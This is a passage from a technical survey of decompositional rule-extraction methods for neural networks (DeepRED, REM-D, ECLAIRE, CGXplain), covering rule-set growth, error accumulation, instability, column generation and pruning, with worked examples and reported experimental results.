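Experiments by Zilke and colleagues show how often this growth becomes a practical problem. The researchers limited each run to 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours. They used five datasets: two artificial functions of five inputs (artif-I and artif-II), letter recognition reduced to two classes, handwritten digits from MNIST (1 against the rest), and an eight-input parity function, which is true when an odd number of its inputs are true.

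| Dataset | Layer sizes, inputs to outputs | Training examples | Runs | Succeeded | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 20,000 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 3,348 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letters | 16-40-30-26 | 1,239 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST | 784-10-5-2 | 12,056 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Parity | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 150 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
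| Total | | | 141 | 76 | 54 | 11 |

The runs for each dataset differed in their C4.5 settings, the amount of input pruning and the share of the training examples that DeepRED could use. The group planned 36 runs per dataset but discarded those in which pruning removed no inputs.

About 46% of the runs failed. Memory usually ran out during merging, when the first two layers had many intermediate rules, as the growth calculation suggests. But Zilke and colleagues attribute all 11 timeouts to large training sets, which their implementation of C4.5 processed too slowly.

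Depth alone does not explain the pattern. More layers mean more substitutions, but the size of the trees determines how much each substitution adds. The parity network had five hidden layers and no failures, while the other networks had two hidden layers and failed in 65 of 129 runs. But the parity network was unusual in three ways that favour small trees. The group had constructed it by hand, none of its layers had more than eight neurons, and it came with only 150 training examples.

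The networks for artif-I and artif-II had identical layer sizes, yet 25 runs failed on artif-I and 13 on artif-II. One likely reason is that artif-I depends on whether some continuous inputs are larger than others, which a tree needs many splits to approximate. But artif-I also had six times as many training examples, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

### How errors can accumulate

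Merging also combines the errors of many approximate trees. These errors are likely whenever C4.5 or C5.0 has to approximate a trained network. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) claims that substitution always contains some error, because rules over the inputs cannot represent every hidden layer perfectly. That claim is too strong, since DeepRED reproduced the parity network perfectly when it had all the training examples.

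To see how large the combined error could become, suppose that each tree is wrong on 1% of the examples that depend on it, and that every path through a tree has three terms. An example first follows a path through the tree over the last hidden layer. The first substitution adds three trees, one for each term on that path. The second adds nine trees and the third adds 27, so the example's class depends on 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 trees.

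By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of the 40 trees is wrong on 1% of examples, then at most 40% of examples get a wrong output from one or more trees.

This 40% is an upper bound. If the errors were independent, at least one tree would be wrong for about 33% of examples. The share would be lower still if the trees tended to fail on the same examples, such as those close to the network's boundary. A wrong tree also does not always change the class, because the example may satisfy another rule for the same class. With five hidden layers, the bound would be 364%, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 100%. Yet when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used REM-D on a network of that depth, the extracted rules still agreed with the network on 87.3% of test examples.

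Early substitution would make the accumulation easy to measure directly, since one could calculate the fidelity of REM-D's current rule set at every layer and see where it drops.

### When the function itself needs many rules

Some functions cannot be described by a small rule set, so a large one does not always mean that the method has added unnecessary rules. Eight-input parity is a clear example. Changing any one input changes the class, so a premise that left out an input would cover examples of both classes. Every premise must therefore test all eight inputs, and it covers only one of the 256 possible combinations. Half of the combinations belong to the positive class, so the smallest correct rule set, with the other class as the default, has 128 rules of 8 terms, or 1,024 terms in total. Zilke and colleagues report that DeepRED's most accurate rule set for parity had exactly this number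 of terms.

A layered description of parity is much shorter. One can compare the eight inputs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and finally the last two results. Each comparison gives true if exactly one of its two values is true, and false otherwise. Two rules with two terms each cover the true cases and two more cover the false cases, so the seven comparisons need at most 28 short rules.

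Merging these rules follows the same arithmetic as before, starting from the two rules for a positive result in the last comparison. Each term can be replaced by either of two premises, and each premise has two terms. The first substitution gives 2 × 2^2 = 8 rules of 4 terms, and the second gives 8 × 2^4 = 128 rules of 8 terms. This is the smallest possible rule set here, and only a different form of rule could make it shorter.

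The XOR task of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the class depends only on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Two rules and a default class describe this function perfectly. The trained network was 96.6% accurate, so those two rules would agree with it on 96.6% of the test examples. REM-D needed an average of 3,337 rules to reach a fidelity of 88.2%. DeepRED with C5.0 averaged 9,150 rules, although a single tree grown on the same 800 training examples could have had at most 800 leaves. Almost all of these rules therefore came from the extraction method and not from the function.

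### Why sizes vary so much between folds

The number of rules also varies widely between runs, which these averages don't show. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, or folds, and repeats the experiment five times, each time testing on a different part. The following table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of rules for three of their tasks. It includes ECLAIRE, which replaces whole premises instead of single terms, for comparison. MB-ER is the task of predicting a breast cancer subtype from gene activity.

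| Task | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 87 ± 16 |
| MB-ER | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 48 ± 15 |
| MAGIC | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 396 ± 75 |

On each of these tasks, a single run must have produced at least three quarters of all the rules that REM-D extracted, because the standard deviation over five runs could not otherwise be close to twice the mean. Shams and colleagues had noticed this problem in their earlier experiments and reported medians for that reason. Their median for the MB-ER task was 103 rules, compared with the later mean of 1,573.

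They suggested that the cause lies in the networks. Training can produce networks that are about equally accurate but not equally interpretable, and they postulated that the more interpretable ones yield fewer rules in less time. This explanation can become circular, because if a small rule set is the only sign that a network is interpretable, then interpretability cannot explain why the rule set is small.

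Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on REM-D, later rejected this explanation and blamed the trees. Decision trees are unstable, meaning a small change in the training examples can produce a very different tree. Term-wise substitution multiplies the differences. If the trees for two terms have two premises each in one fold and four each in another, one rule becomes 4 rules in the first fold and 16 in the second. ECLAIRE also uses trees, but it adds their rules instead of multiplying them, and its rule sets varied much less.

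The comparison with ECLAIRE is good evidence that merging amplifies differences, but it does not show what causes them. In the example with three hidden layers, increasing b from 3 to 4 would multiply the number of merged rules by 56. The effect would be the same whether the extra premises came from an unstable tree or from a network whose activations were harder to describe, and ECLAIRE would reduce the variation in both cases. Each fold also changed both the training examples and the network, so the results cannot separate their effects.

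An experiment could separate the effects of the networks and the trees by varying one at a time. It would train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then run REM-D on each one with several random samples of the training examples. If rule sets from the same network had similar sizes, while those from different networks did not, the networks would be the main cause. Large differences between samples for the same network would suggest that the trees were responsible. To avoid the circularity, the experiment would also need a measure of interpretability that does not depend on REM-D, such as the size of a tree trained directly on the network's predictions.

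In a related 2023 test, Hemker and colleagues kept the network and data folds fixed and changed only the random seed of the extraction method. ECLAIRE still produced different rules, while their own method, which does not use trees, produced identical ones. Tree-based extraction can therefore be unstable even when the network stays the same, which supports the explanation based on trees. However, they did not test REM-D, and they checked whether the rules were identical, not how much the sizes of the rule sets varied. Differences between networks could still account for much of the variation in REM-D.

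## Replacing whole rules at once with ECLAIRE and CGXplain

DeepRED and REM-D multiply rules because they replace each term of a premise separately and then have to pair up the replacements. ECLAIRE (Efficient CLAuse-wIse Rule Extraction), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021, replaces the whole premise in one step, which is called clause-wise substitution. For the premise h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6, it learns a single set of rules that predicts whether both terms are true. CGXplain (2023) keeps much of ECLAIRE's procedure but builds its rules by linear programming instead of growing trees.

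### How ECLAIRE works

ECLAIRE needs only a trained network and a set of unlabelled examples. It goes through the following steps for each hidden layer:

1. It fits rules that predict the network's class from the layer's activations.
2. It takes one of these intermediate rules and labels every example TRUE or FALSE, depending on whether the example's activations satisfy the premise.
3. It fits rules that predict this label from the network's inputs.
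4. It keeps the rules that conclude TRUE, gives them the class of the intermediate rule, and adds them to the final rule set.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the layer's other intermediate rules.

The final rule set pools the results from all hidden layers. ECLAIRE classifies a new example by a majority vote of the matching rules, or assigns a default class if no rules match.

The small network with eight examples has only one hidden layer, so it needs a single pass:

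| Intermediate rule | Examples that satisfy the premise | Rule over the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IF h1 > 0.35 THEN A | 1, 2 | IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN A |
| IF h1 ≤ 0.35 AND h2 > 0.35 THEN A | 3, 4 | IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN A |
| IF h1 ≤ 0.35 AND h2 ≤ 0.35 THEN B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | None |

ECLAIRE finds the same two rules for class A as term-wise substitution, but none for class B. The premise of the intermediate rule for B holds for exactly the four examples that the network assigns to B, so predicting the premise from the inputs is the same task as predicting the class. As before, every split has zero information gain, so the tree remains a single leaf with four TRUE and four FALSE examples. If the learner breaks this tie in favour of FALSE, as assumed in the table, ECLAIRE adds no rule for B, and inputs reach class B only if B is the default.

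Term-wise substitution copes better with this premise. It replaces h1 ≤ 0.35 and h2 ≤ 0.35 separately, and a tree can easily learn either of them from the inputs. Combining the replacements gives two correct rules for class B:

- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN B
- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN B

For ECLAIRE to improve on PedC5.0, which learns the class directly from the inputs, its intermediate rules have to divide a class into parts that are easier to learn than the whole class. In the example, they divided A into two easy parts and left B in one piece. If a hidden layer separated the classes so well that one rule covered each of them, ECLAIRE would face the same learning task as PedC5.0 for that layer.

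### Why the counts now add

If a hidden layer has two intermediate rules, and the trees over the inputs give N1 replacements for one premise and N2 for the other, ECLAIRE adds N1 + N2 rules to the final set. The number of terms in each premise doesn't affect this total, because the learner treats each premise as a single label.

If a network has three hidden layers, one intermediate rule per layer and three replacements for each rule, the final set has 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 rules. A fourth hidden layer would bring the total to 12. In the earlier example, term-wise substitution through three hidden layers produced almost 4.8 million rules before cleaning. A real layer usually has more than one intermediate rule, but even ten per layer, with three replacements each, would give only 90 rules across three layers.

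The number of training examples also limits the total number of rules. If the learner turns the paths of its tree into rules unchanged, each of the N examples satisfies exactly one premise for a given hidden layer. Each replacement for a premise comes from a leaf with at least one example that satisfies the premise, and no two replacements for the same premise share an example. A layer can therefore add at most N rules, and d layers can add at most dN. For the XOR network, that limit is 3 × 800 = 2,400 rules, about a quarter of what DeepRED with C5.0 averaged. C5.0 can exceed the limit in principle because it drops terms from its rules, which lets premises overlap.

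Errors also accumulate less. However deep the network is, each final rule depends on two approximations, one from the activations to the class and one from the inputs to the premise. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected this to make ECLAIRE more accurate than methods that nest an approximation for every layer.

They also expected the vote to help, and compared it to a random forest, which averages many trees grown on varied versions of the same data. Suppose each of three hidden layers casts one vote and is wrong on 10% of examples. If the errors were independent, at least two layers would be wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of examples. The real benefit is probably smaller. The layers belong to one network, and ECLAIRE describes them all with tests on the same inputs, so their rules are likely to be wrong on the same examples near the network's decision boundary.

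### The runtime theorem

Let N be the number of examples, d the number of hidden layers, and m the largest number of columns in any layer, including the inputs. Suppose that the time the tree learner needs grows as N^a × m^b. The theorem by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues states that ECLAIRE's running time then grows no faster than

d × N^max(3, a+1) × m^b.

They put the running time of C5.0 at N² × m, so a is 2 and b is 1. This gives O(dN³m), where O notation omits constant factors.

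The proof starts from the size of a tree, which has at most N leaves and N − 1 tests. The tree therefore gives at most N rules, each with at most N − 1 terms. For one hidden layer, the work consists of four parts:

- Fitting the intermediate rules takes one run of the learner, or N^a × m^b.
- Labelling the examples means checking up to N premises, with up to N − 1 terms each, on N examples. This takes on the order of N³ steps.
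- Fitting rules over the inputs takes one run of the learner for each premise, or up to N^(a+1) × m^b.
- Adding the replacements means copying up to N rules of up to N − 1 terms for each of up to N premises, which is again on the order of N³.

The largest of these terms grow as N³ and N^(a+1) × m^b, which gives the exponent in the theorem. Multiplying by the number of hidden layers completes the proof. A faster learner could not bring the exponent in this bound below three, because labelling the examples and copying the rules already contribute the N³ term.

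ECLAIRE processes each hidden layer once, so its running time grows linearly with the network's depth d, rather than exponentially as in DeepRED and REM-D. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believe it is the first decompositional method that runs in polynomial time on networks of any architecture. ECLAIRE also processes the layers independently, so a computer can work on several at once, and their experiments used up to six threads.

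With cubic growth, doubling the number of examples can make extraction take eight times as long. But this bound is for the worst possible tree, in which every example has its own leaf and one path runs through all N − 1 tests. If each of three hidden layers gave 20 intermediate rules, ECLAIRE would run the learner 3 × 21 = 63 times. This can still be slow on large datasets, and the group tested several ways of pruning the intermediate rules and the training data.

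### What ECLAIRE gives up

ECLAIRE never connects one hidden layer to another, whereas DeepRED's intermediate rules describe how the network might build a feature in stages. An ECLAIRE user who wanted to know how layer 3 uses layer 2 would have to fit further rules. ECLAIRE also describes individual neurons only when a premise has a single term.

The result is a voting ensemble, so a single rule is less informative on its own. If an input satisfies three rules for class A and two for class B, the ensemble predicts A even though the two rules for B also match. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, a 2024 paper that uses ECLAIRE as one component of a larger system, describes the rules as predicting the class collectively. REM-D's rules also vote, but in DeepRED's rule set for a class, one matching rule is enough to assign an example to that class.

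The hidden layers may have unequal influence on the vote. If every tree fitted perfectly, each example would satisfy exactly one rule from each layer. But the learner grows the trees for different premises independently, so an example may satisfy replacements for two premises from the same layer, or for none.

*REMIX*, the code library that accompanies ECLAIRE, can make such a rule set somewhat easier to read by returning all the rules that matched an example along with the prediction. It uses simple majority voting by default but can also weight the votes, for instance by a rule's confidence, which is the share of training examples satisfying its premise that belong to the class it predicts.

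### Many classes and ECLAIRE*

Clause-wise substitution becomes harder when there are many classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE did worse than PedC5.0 on the Letter Recognition dataset, which has 20,000 examples and 26 classes. They suspect that the labels in step 2 were too unbalanced.

Five-fold cross-validation leaves 16,000 examples for training, or about 615 per letter. Suppose a hidden layer gives ten intermediate rules for each letter. An average premise then holds for about 62 examples, or 0.4% of the training set. A tree that predicts FALSE for every example is right 99.6% of the time, so splitting can improve its accuracy very little. If the tree is just a single FALSE leaf, step 4 has no rule to keep, and that part of the letter's examples gets no votes from the layer. This problem is less likely with term-wise substitution, because a single test such as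 h2 > 0.5 usually divides the examples more evenly than a conjunction of several tests.

Giving more weight to the rarer label in C5.0 helped slightly, and the group left better remedies to future work. But imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. When the group replaced C5.0 with CART throughout, ECLAIRE's rules were about as faithful as those of the corresponding pedagogical baseline, even though the labels for CART would also have been unbalanced. The outcome therefore also depends on how a learner and its settings handle rare labels.

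ECLAIRE* is a variant that treats the inputs as a further layer. Besides the intermediate rules for each hidden layer, it fits rules that predict the network's class directly from the inputs, as PedC5.0 does. These rules need no translation in principle, since their premises already test inputs. ECLAIRE* in effect pools PedC5.0's rules with ECLAIRE's and lets them all vote.

On Letter Recognition, ECLAIRE* did better than both ECLAIRE and PedC5.0. A likely reason is that the rules learned directly from the inputs supply votes for letters that the substitution step misses, while the rules from the hidden layers correct some of PedC5.0's mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not establish whether the improvement extends to other kinds of data. They call the variant eclectic, in the sense of the 1995 taxonomy. In *REMIX*, the variant is optional, and the default uses only the hidden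 layers.

### Three complaints about earlier methods

ECLAIRE can work with any rule learner. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used C5.0 to make the comparison with DeepRED and REM-D fair, and mentioned column generation as a more recent alternative. Hemker and colleagues used column generation in CGXplain (CGX), which they presented at an ICLR workshop in 2023. Two of the three people behind CGX, Shams and Jamnik, had also worked on REM-D and ECLAIRE. Hemker and colleagues criticize the earlier methods on alignment, complexity and stability, and suspect that most of the problems come from using trees.

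**Alignment** is the extent to which the rule set makes the same predictions as the network and relies on the same inputs. Fidelity measures only the predictions. Suppose a dataset records each patient's height in both centimetres and inches. A network could rely entirely on one column and a rule set on the other, and their predictions would still match for every patient. When inputs are only correlated, the mismatch is harder to notice.

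Hemker and colleagues therefore also compare two rankings of the inputs by importance, one for the rule set and one for the network. The ranking for the network comes from SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an individual prediction. The measure of agreement is Ranked Biased Overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(k−1) × A_k

Here, A_k is the share of the top k inputs that the two rankings have in common, and the sum runs over all k. The constant p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the rankings.

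For example, suppose the rule set ranks three inputs as age, weight, blood pressure, and the network ranks them as weight, age, blood pressure. The top inputs differ, so A_1 is 0. Both rankings have the same inputs in their top two and top three places, so A_2 and A_3 are both 1. With p = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375. Identical rankings of three inputs would score 0.875.

CGX scored higher than ECLAIRE on this measure on all five datasets. But SHAP and LIME only approximate which inputs the network relies on, and both can mislead when inputs are correlated. Correlated inputs are also the situation that motivated the measure. A high score shows that the rule set agrees with other explanations of the network, which is only indirect evidence that the rules rely on the same inputs as the network.

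Complexity is the total number of terms in the rule set, the same count Zilke and colleagues used for DeepRED. The criticism of earlier methods is that they aim only for accuracy, and that limiting the depth of their trees to get fewer rules reduces performance too much.

**Stability** means that repeated runs on the same network return identical rules. When only the random seed changed, CGX passed this test and ECLAIRE did not. Any difference in the rules counts as a failure, even a threshold moving from 0.50 to 0.51. However, a method can pass even if its rules change completely when the network is retrained or a few examples are removed.

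The test also provides less evidence about trees than it may appear to, because a greedy tree learner with no random steps always grows the same tree from the same table. The differences between ECLAIRE's runs must therefore come from a random element in its implementation. Anyone who only needs repeatable output can fix the seed, as *REMIX* does by default in its experiments.

### How column generation builds a rule set

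*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes a learner that chooses whole premises, whereas a tree learner chooses one test at a time. It builds a rule set for one class, here called the positive class. The rule set classifies an example as positive if the example satisfies at least one premise, and as negative otherwise.

The learner first turns every numerical column into yes-or-no tests, such as age > 40 and age ≤ 40. In the experiments, the thresholds were the deciles, nine values that divide the examples into ten groups of equal size. Ten inputs then give 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 tests, which can form 955,860 different three-term premises.

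Dash and colleagues select a few premises from this enormous list to minimise a penalty called the Hamming loss. A positive example that satisfies none of the selected premises adds 1 to the loss. A negative example adds 1 for every selected premise it satisfies, because all of those premises would have to be removed for the example to be classified correctly. The selection must also stay within a complexity limit, where each rule counts as 1 plus its number of terms.

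Each premise is either in the rule set or out of it, which makes this an integer program, a kind of problem that is hard to solve at scale. Letting premises be partly selected, for instance by half, turns it into a linear program, which is much easier. The linear program would still have a variable, or column, for every possible premise. Column generation avoids writing them all out:

1. Solve the linear program with only a small set of premises.
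2. Use the solution to calculate how much each missing premise could improve it.
3. Find the most promising missing premise and add it to the set.
4. Repeat until no missing premise would improve the solution.
5. Solve the integer program with the premises collected so far, so that each is fully in or out.

The calculation in step 2 relies on dual values, which come with the solution of any linear program. In this one, each positive example has a dual value between 0 and 1 that indicates how much the loss would fall if a new premise covered it. The value is 1 for an example that no selected premise covers. The budget has a dual value too, written λ, for the worth of one more unit of complexity. The reduced cost of a missing premise is then

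(number of negative examples it covers) − (sum of the dual values of the positive examples it covers) + λ × (1 + its number of terms).

Adding a premise can improve the solution if its reduced cost is negative. Finding the premise with the lowest reduced cost is itself an integer program, called the pricing problem. It builds a single premise from the available tests without listing all the candidates.

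In CGX, the user sets the price of complexity directly. Hemker and colleagues replace λ with two settings, λ0 for each rule and λ1 for each term. The eight examples of the small network show how this works, with A as the positive class, 0.5 as the only threshold, and both settings at 0.1. At the start, no premise has been selected, so every example of class A has a dual value of 1:

| Premise | Examples of A covered | Examples of B covered | Reduced cost |
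|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0.5 | 1, 2 | 7, 8 | 2 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 | 1, 2 | None | 0 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −1.7 |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 | 3, 4 | None | 0 − 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −1.7 |

The learner adds the two premises with negative reduced costs, one after the other. They cover all of class A and none of class B, and no remaining premise has a negative reduced cost. If the user raised λ0 to 2, each of the two would have a reduced cost of 0.2, and the learner would select neither.

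Column generation found the same rules for class A as CRED and ECLAIRE, but it found them from the raw inputs, without the hidden layer, because the pricing problem evaluates the two tests together. The example suggests that the benefit of hidden layers depends partly on the learner. This is consistent with Hemker and colleagues' results on XOR, where column generation recovered nearly the exact thresholds from the inputs and the network's predictions.

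When column generation runs to completion, the linear program also gives a lower bound on the loss of any rule set within the budget, so a user can tell how far the selected rules are from the best possible ones on the training examples. This guarantee is practical only for small datasets, which Dash and colleagues loosely define as those with fewer than a couple of thousand examples and a few hundred yes-or-no tests. For larger datasets, they stop the pricing problem after a time limit and continue with a faster, approximate search. For the largest, they also randomly sample the examples and tests.

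These shortcuts could undermine CGX's claim to guarantee identical explanations. A search with a time limit can return different rules on a faster computer, and one that samples randomly can return different rules for each seed. With thresholds at the deciles, XOR would count as small, but each of the tumour datasets, with about 1,000 inputs, would produce about 18,000 tests. Hemker and colleagues' experiments support the claim for their own implementation, but not every form of column generation guarantees stability.

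Other goals are easy to add because each requires only another constraint or another term in the objective function. For example, Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2021) extended the method to limit how much error rates may differ between groups of people.

### The two versions of CGX

CGX-ped, the pedagogical version, works like PedC5.0 but uses column generation as its learner.

CGX-dec is the decompositional version, which starts from the rules of CGX-ped and uses the hidden layers to look for corrections. For each hidden layer, it takes these steps:

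1. It labels every training example by whether CGX-ped and the network disagree on its class.
2. It uses column generation to fit rules that predict these disagreements from the layer's activations.
3. For each such rule, it forms candidate premises from tests on the inputs and picks the one that best matches the rule's results.
4. It adds the new rule to the rule set only if this raises the fidelity.

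Suppose CGX-ped agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 training examples. The rules for a hidden layer must then pick out the other 50. If some of those 50 share unusual activations, a short rule may identify them, even though nothing obvious in the inputs sets them apart. But the more often CGX-ped agrees with the network, the fewer disagreements remain to learn from, so CGX-dec can have the same kind of imbalance that ECLAIRE had on letters.

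Step 3 goes from the hidden layer straight to the inputs, which Hemker and colleagues call direct rule substitution. They present it as a way to avoid the errors that build up when earlier methods, including ECLAIRE, work back through the layers. That criticism applies to DeepRED and REM-D but not to ECLAIRE, which also goes straight to the inputs. ECLAIRE differs from CGX-dec in that it keeps every replacement that concludes TRUE, while CGX-dec keeps only the best candidate.

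Trying out candidates can take a lot of computation. With 180 tests, there are 16,110 possible pairs, and with 18,000 tests there are about 162 million, so CGX-dec needs a limit on the combinations it forms. Hemker and colleagues acknowledge that the running time depends heavily on the number of inputs and hidden layers, and suggest CGX-ped for very deep networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a later method, avoids layer-by-layer substitution because of the computation it requires.

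Because of the check in step 4, CGX-dec should never be less faithful than CGX-ped on the examples used for the check. If no correction passes, the two versions return the same rules, as they did on XOR. Hemker and colleagues describe this as the worst case, but the pseudocode uses only training examples, so a correction that fits a few of them by chance could still lower fidelity on new ones.

CGX-dec is also limited in which mistakes it can correct if it keeps the form of rule set that Dash and colleagues use. Such a rule set classifies an example as positive if the example satisfies at least one premise. Adding a premise can therefore only turn negative predictions positive, so CGX-dec could not correct examples that CGX-ped had wrongly classified as positive. It is unclear whether this limit applies, because the published pseudocode does not specify which class an added rule predicts.

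CGX-dec differs from ECLAIRE in several ways at once:

| | ECLAIRE | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | C5.0 | Column generation |
| Initial rule set | Empty | Rules from CGX-ped |
| What the rules for a hidden layer predict | The network's class | Disagreements between CGX-ped and the network |
| Replacements for a premise | All rules that conclude TRUE | The candidate with the lowest error |
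| Rules that enter the final set | All replacements | Only those that raise fidelity |

Any of these changes could make the rule set smaller, so comparing ECLAIRE with CGX-dec cannot confirm Hemker and colleagues' suspicion that trees were the main problem. Comparing CGX-ped with PedC5.0 is more informative because they differ mainly in the learner. A direct test would replace C5.0 with column generation in ECLAIRE and leave the other steps unchanged.

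## Pruning inputs, trees and intermediate rules

Even ECLAIRE's rule sets can become large. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 130,065 examples, ECLAIRE took about 49 minutes and returned nearly 1,500 rules. DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE therefore also prune inputs, tree branches, rules or training data.

With term-wise substitution, pruning before merging saves far more than pruning after it. In the earlier example with three hidden layers, three replacements for each term led to 3^14, or almost 4.8 million, rules. If smaller trees gave two replacements for each term, there would be 2^14, or 16,384, rules, about 292 times fewer. Deleting a third of the merged rules would still leave 3.2 million, and the method would already have used the time and memory needed to build them all. Pruning the finished rules could not have helped the DeepRED runs that ran out of memory during merging.

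Rule counts in ECLAIRE add rather than multiply, so removing a quarter of the intermediate rules removes only about a quarter of the final ones. Early pruning still saves time because the learner doesn't have to translate the discarded rules.

The effect of early pruning is harder to predict than that of pruning the finished rules. A program can delete a finished rule and measure the change in fidelity. Before merging, it can evaluate only one input, one tree or one layer at a time, and a bad choice affects every merged rule that depends on it.

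### Inputs

DeepRED can remove inputs with a technique from RxREN, a pedagogical method that Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2012. The technique works as follows:

1. It sets one input to zero in every example and records which examples the network now misclassifies. It repeats this for each input.
2. It removes the input that matters least, by setting that input's weights to zero. If several inputs tie for last place, it removes them together.
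3. It continues with the next least important input for as long as the network's accuracy stays within a set loss.

The network is never retrained. Testing inputs one at a time can misjudge duplicates. If two inputs hold the same information and the network relies equally on both, it may still perform well after losing one but not after losing both. The two could tie as the least important inputs, and the technique could then remove both together, or removing them could use up the permitted loss before the technique reaches inputs that are irrelevant.

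Zilke first tried the technique on a network for MNIST, whose inputs are the 784 pixels of an image:

| Inputs kept | Error on training examples | Error on test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.89% | 4.67% |
| 657 | 0.88% | 4.63% |
| 580 | 1.32% | 4.95% |
| 465 | 4.37% | 6.84% |
| 355 | 11.62% | 12.45% |

Removing 204 pixels, about a quarter of them, raised the test error by less than 0.3 percentage points. Beyond that, the error rose quickly.

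In the main experiments, Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED without input pruning and with permitted losses of 5% and 10%. They compared results for 13 combinations of C4.5 settings and training set size in which at least two of these three options succeeded. In eight of the 13, DeepRED produced rules only with pruning. Pruned and unpruned rule sets can therefore be compared in at most five combinations, and in these a permitted loss of 5% always reduced the number of terms. Raising the permitted loss to 10% usually reduced it further, except in some runs on letters, where the largest increase was from one term to four.

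Fidelity showed no clear trend. On artif-I, the 10% setting gave the shortest rules and the highest fidelity. One rule set for this task had only four rules and twelve terms, and agreed with the network on about 93% of test examples. It did not use inputs x4 and x5, which RxREN had removed, although the function that defines artif-I includes a rule that applies when x3 > x4, x4 > x5 and x2 > 0.

The missing inputs explain nearly all of the 7% disagreement. In artif-I, x1 is smaller than x2 in 40% of examples, and the class of those examples depends only on whether this rule applies. Because the inputs are random, x3 > x4 > x5 holds in one-sixth of them, or 6.7% of all examples, and a few cases with x1 above x2 bring the total to about 7%. Pruning probably raised fidelity overall because ignoring comparisons such as x3 > x4 caused fewer errors than approximating them badly.

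MNIST shows the opposite risk. All four successful runs used pruning. Without it, one run on a tenth of the training examples extracted 275,104 rules, but computing their fidelity exceeded the 24-hour limit. Fidelity was much worse with a permitted loss of 10% than with 5%, though only one pair of successful runs differed in this setting alone. The extremes Zilke reports for MNIST are a rule set of 120,426 terms with 94% fidelity and a single one-term rule with 87% fidelity.

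The technique limits the loss of accuracy, but fidelity can fall further because pruning may correct some mistakes while introducing others. If a two-class network falls from 99% to 94% accuracy, the original and pruned versions disagree on between 5% and 7% of examples. If it falls from 90% to 85%, they can disagree on as many as 25%. The same limit on accuracy loss therefore guarantees less fidelity when the original network is less accurate.

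Zilke also considered removing connections with small weights inside the network, using a criterion from an older method, FERNN. On sufficiently large datasets, the criterion removed no connections for most hidden neurons, so he left it out of DeepRED.

### Trees

DeepRED stops a tree from growing in three ways. C4.5 makes a node into a leaf if one class is dominant enough or if the node holds too few examples, and no path can have more than ten tests. Zilke and colleagues tried three pairs of values for the first two limits:

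- 92% dominance and a minimum size of 2% of the training examples
- 95% dominance and a minimum size of 1%
- 99% dominance and no minimum size

The dominance limit can remove whole terms. Suppose h2 > 0.5 is true for 7% of the examples. The other 93% exceed a limit of 92% at the root, so C4.5 makes no split and finds no rule for h2 > 0.5. Merging then cannot replace the term, and every rule that contains it disappears. A limit of 99% would let this tree grow, at the risk of producing too many rules elsewhere. Zilke found no setting that worked well for every network. He suggested that C4.5 could instead stop growing trees when memory seems likely to run out.

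REM-D and ECLAIRE rely on the minimum split size μ. For REM-D, Shams and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and kept the one that gave the most accurate final rules. In the later comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the best values for the two methods often differed widely. The table below also gives them as shares of N, the number of examples in the dataset. MB-HIST is a second tumour task, which distinguishes two types of breast cancer by tissue structure.

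| Task | N | Best μ for ECLAIRE | Best μ for REM-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 2 (0.002N) | 33 (0.033N) |
| MB-ER | 1,980 | 5 (0.0025N) | 5 (0.0025N) |
| MB-HIST | 1,695 | 9 (0.0053N) | 5 (0.0029N) |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 50 (0.0026N) | 700 (0.037N) |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 104 (0.0008N) | 3,252 (0.025N) |
| Letters | 20,000 | 8 (0.0004N) | 6,000 (0.3N) |

REM-D needed a large minimum size for splitting nodes to finish within the time limit, but this overpruned the trees, stopping them before they captured the distinctions the network makes. On Letters, C5.0 could split only nodes holding at least 30% of the training examples, so it could not separate the letters in smaller groups, though a typical letter accounts for only about 4% of the examples. The resulting rules agreed with the network on 4% of test examples, which is about as good as guessing among 26 letters.

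Overpruned trees can still produce a large rule set. REM-D returned an average of 13,144 rules on Letters because merging multiplied the rules that were left. On MiniBooNE, it returned fewer rules than ECLAIRE (1,183 against 1,485), but its fidelity was lower (87.3% against 94.6%). The two methods differ in more than μ, so pruning may not account for the whole gap.

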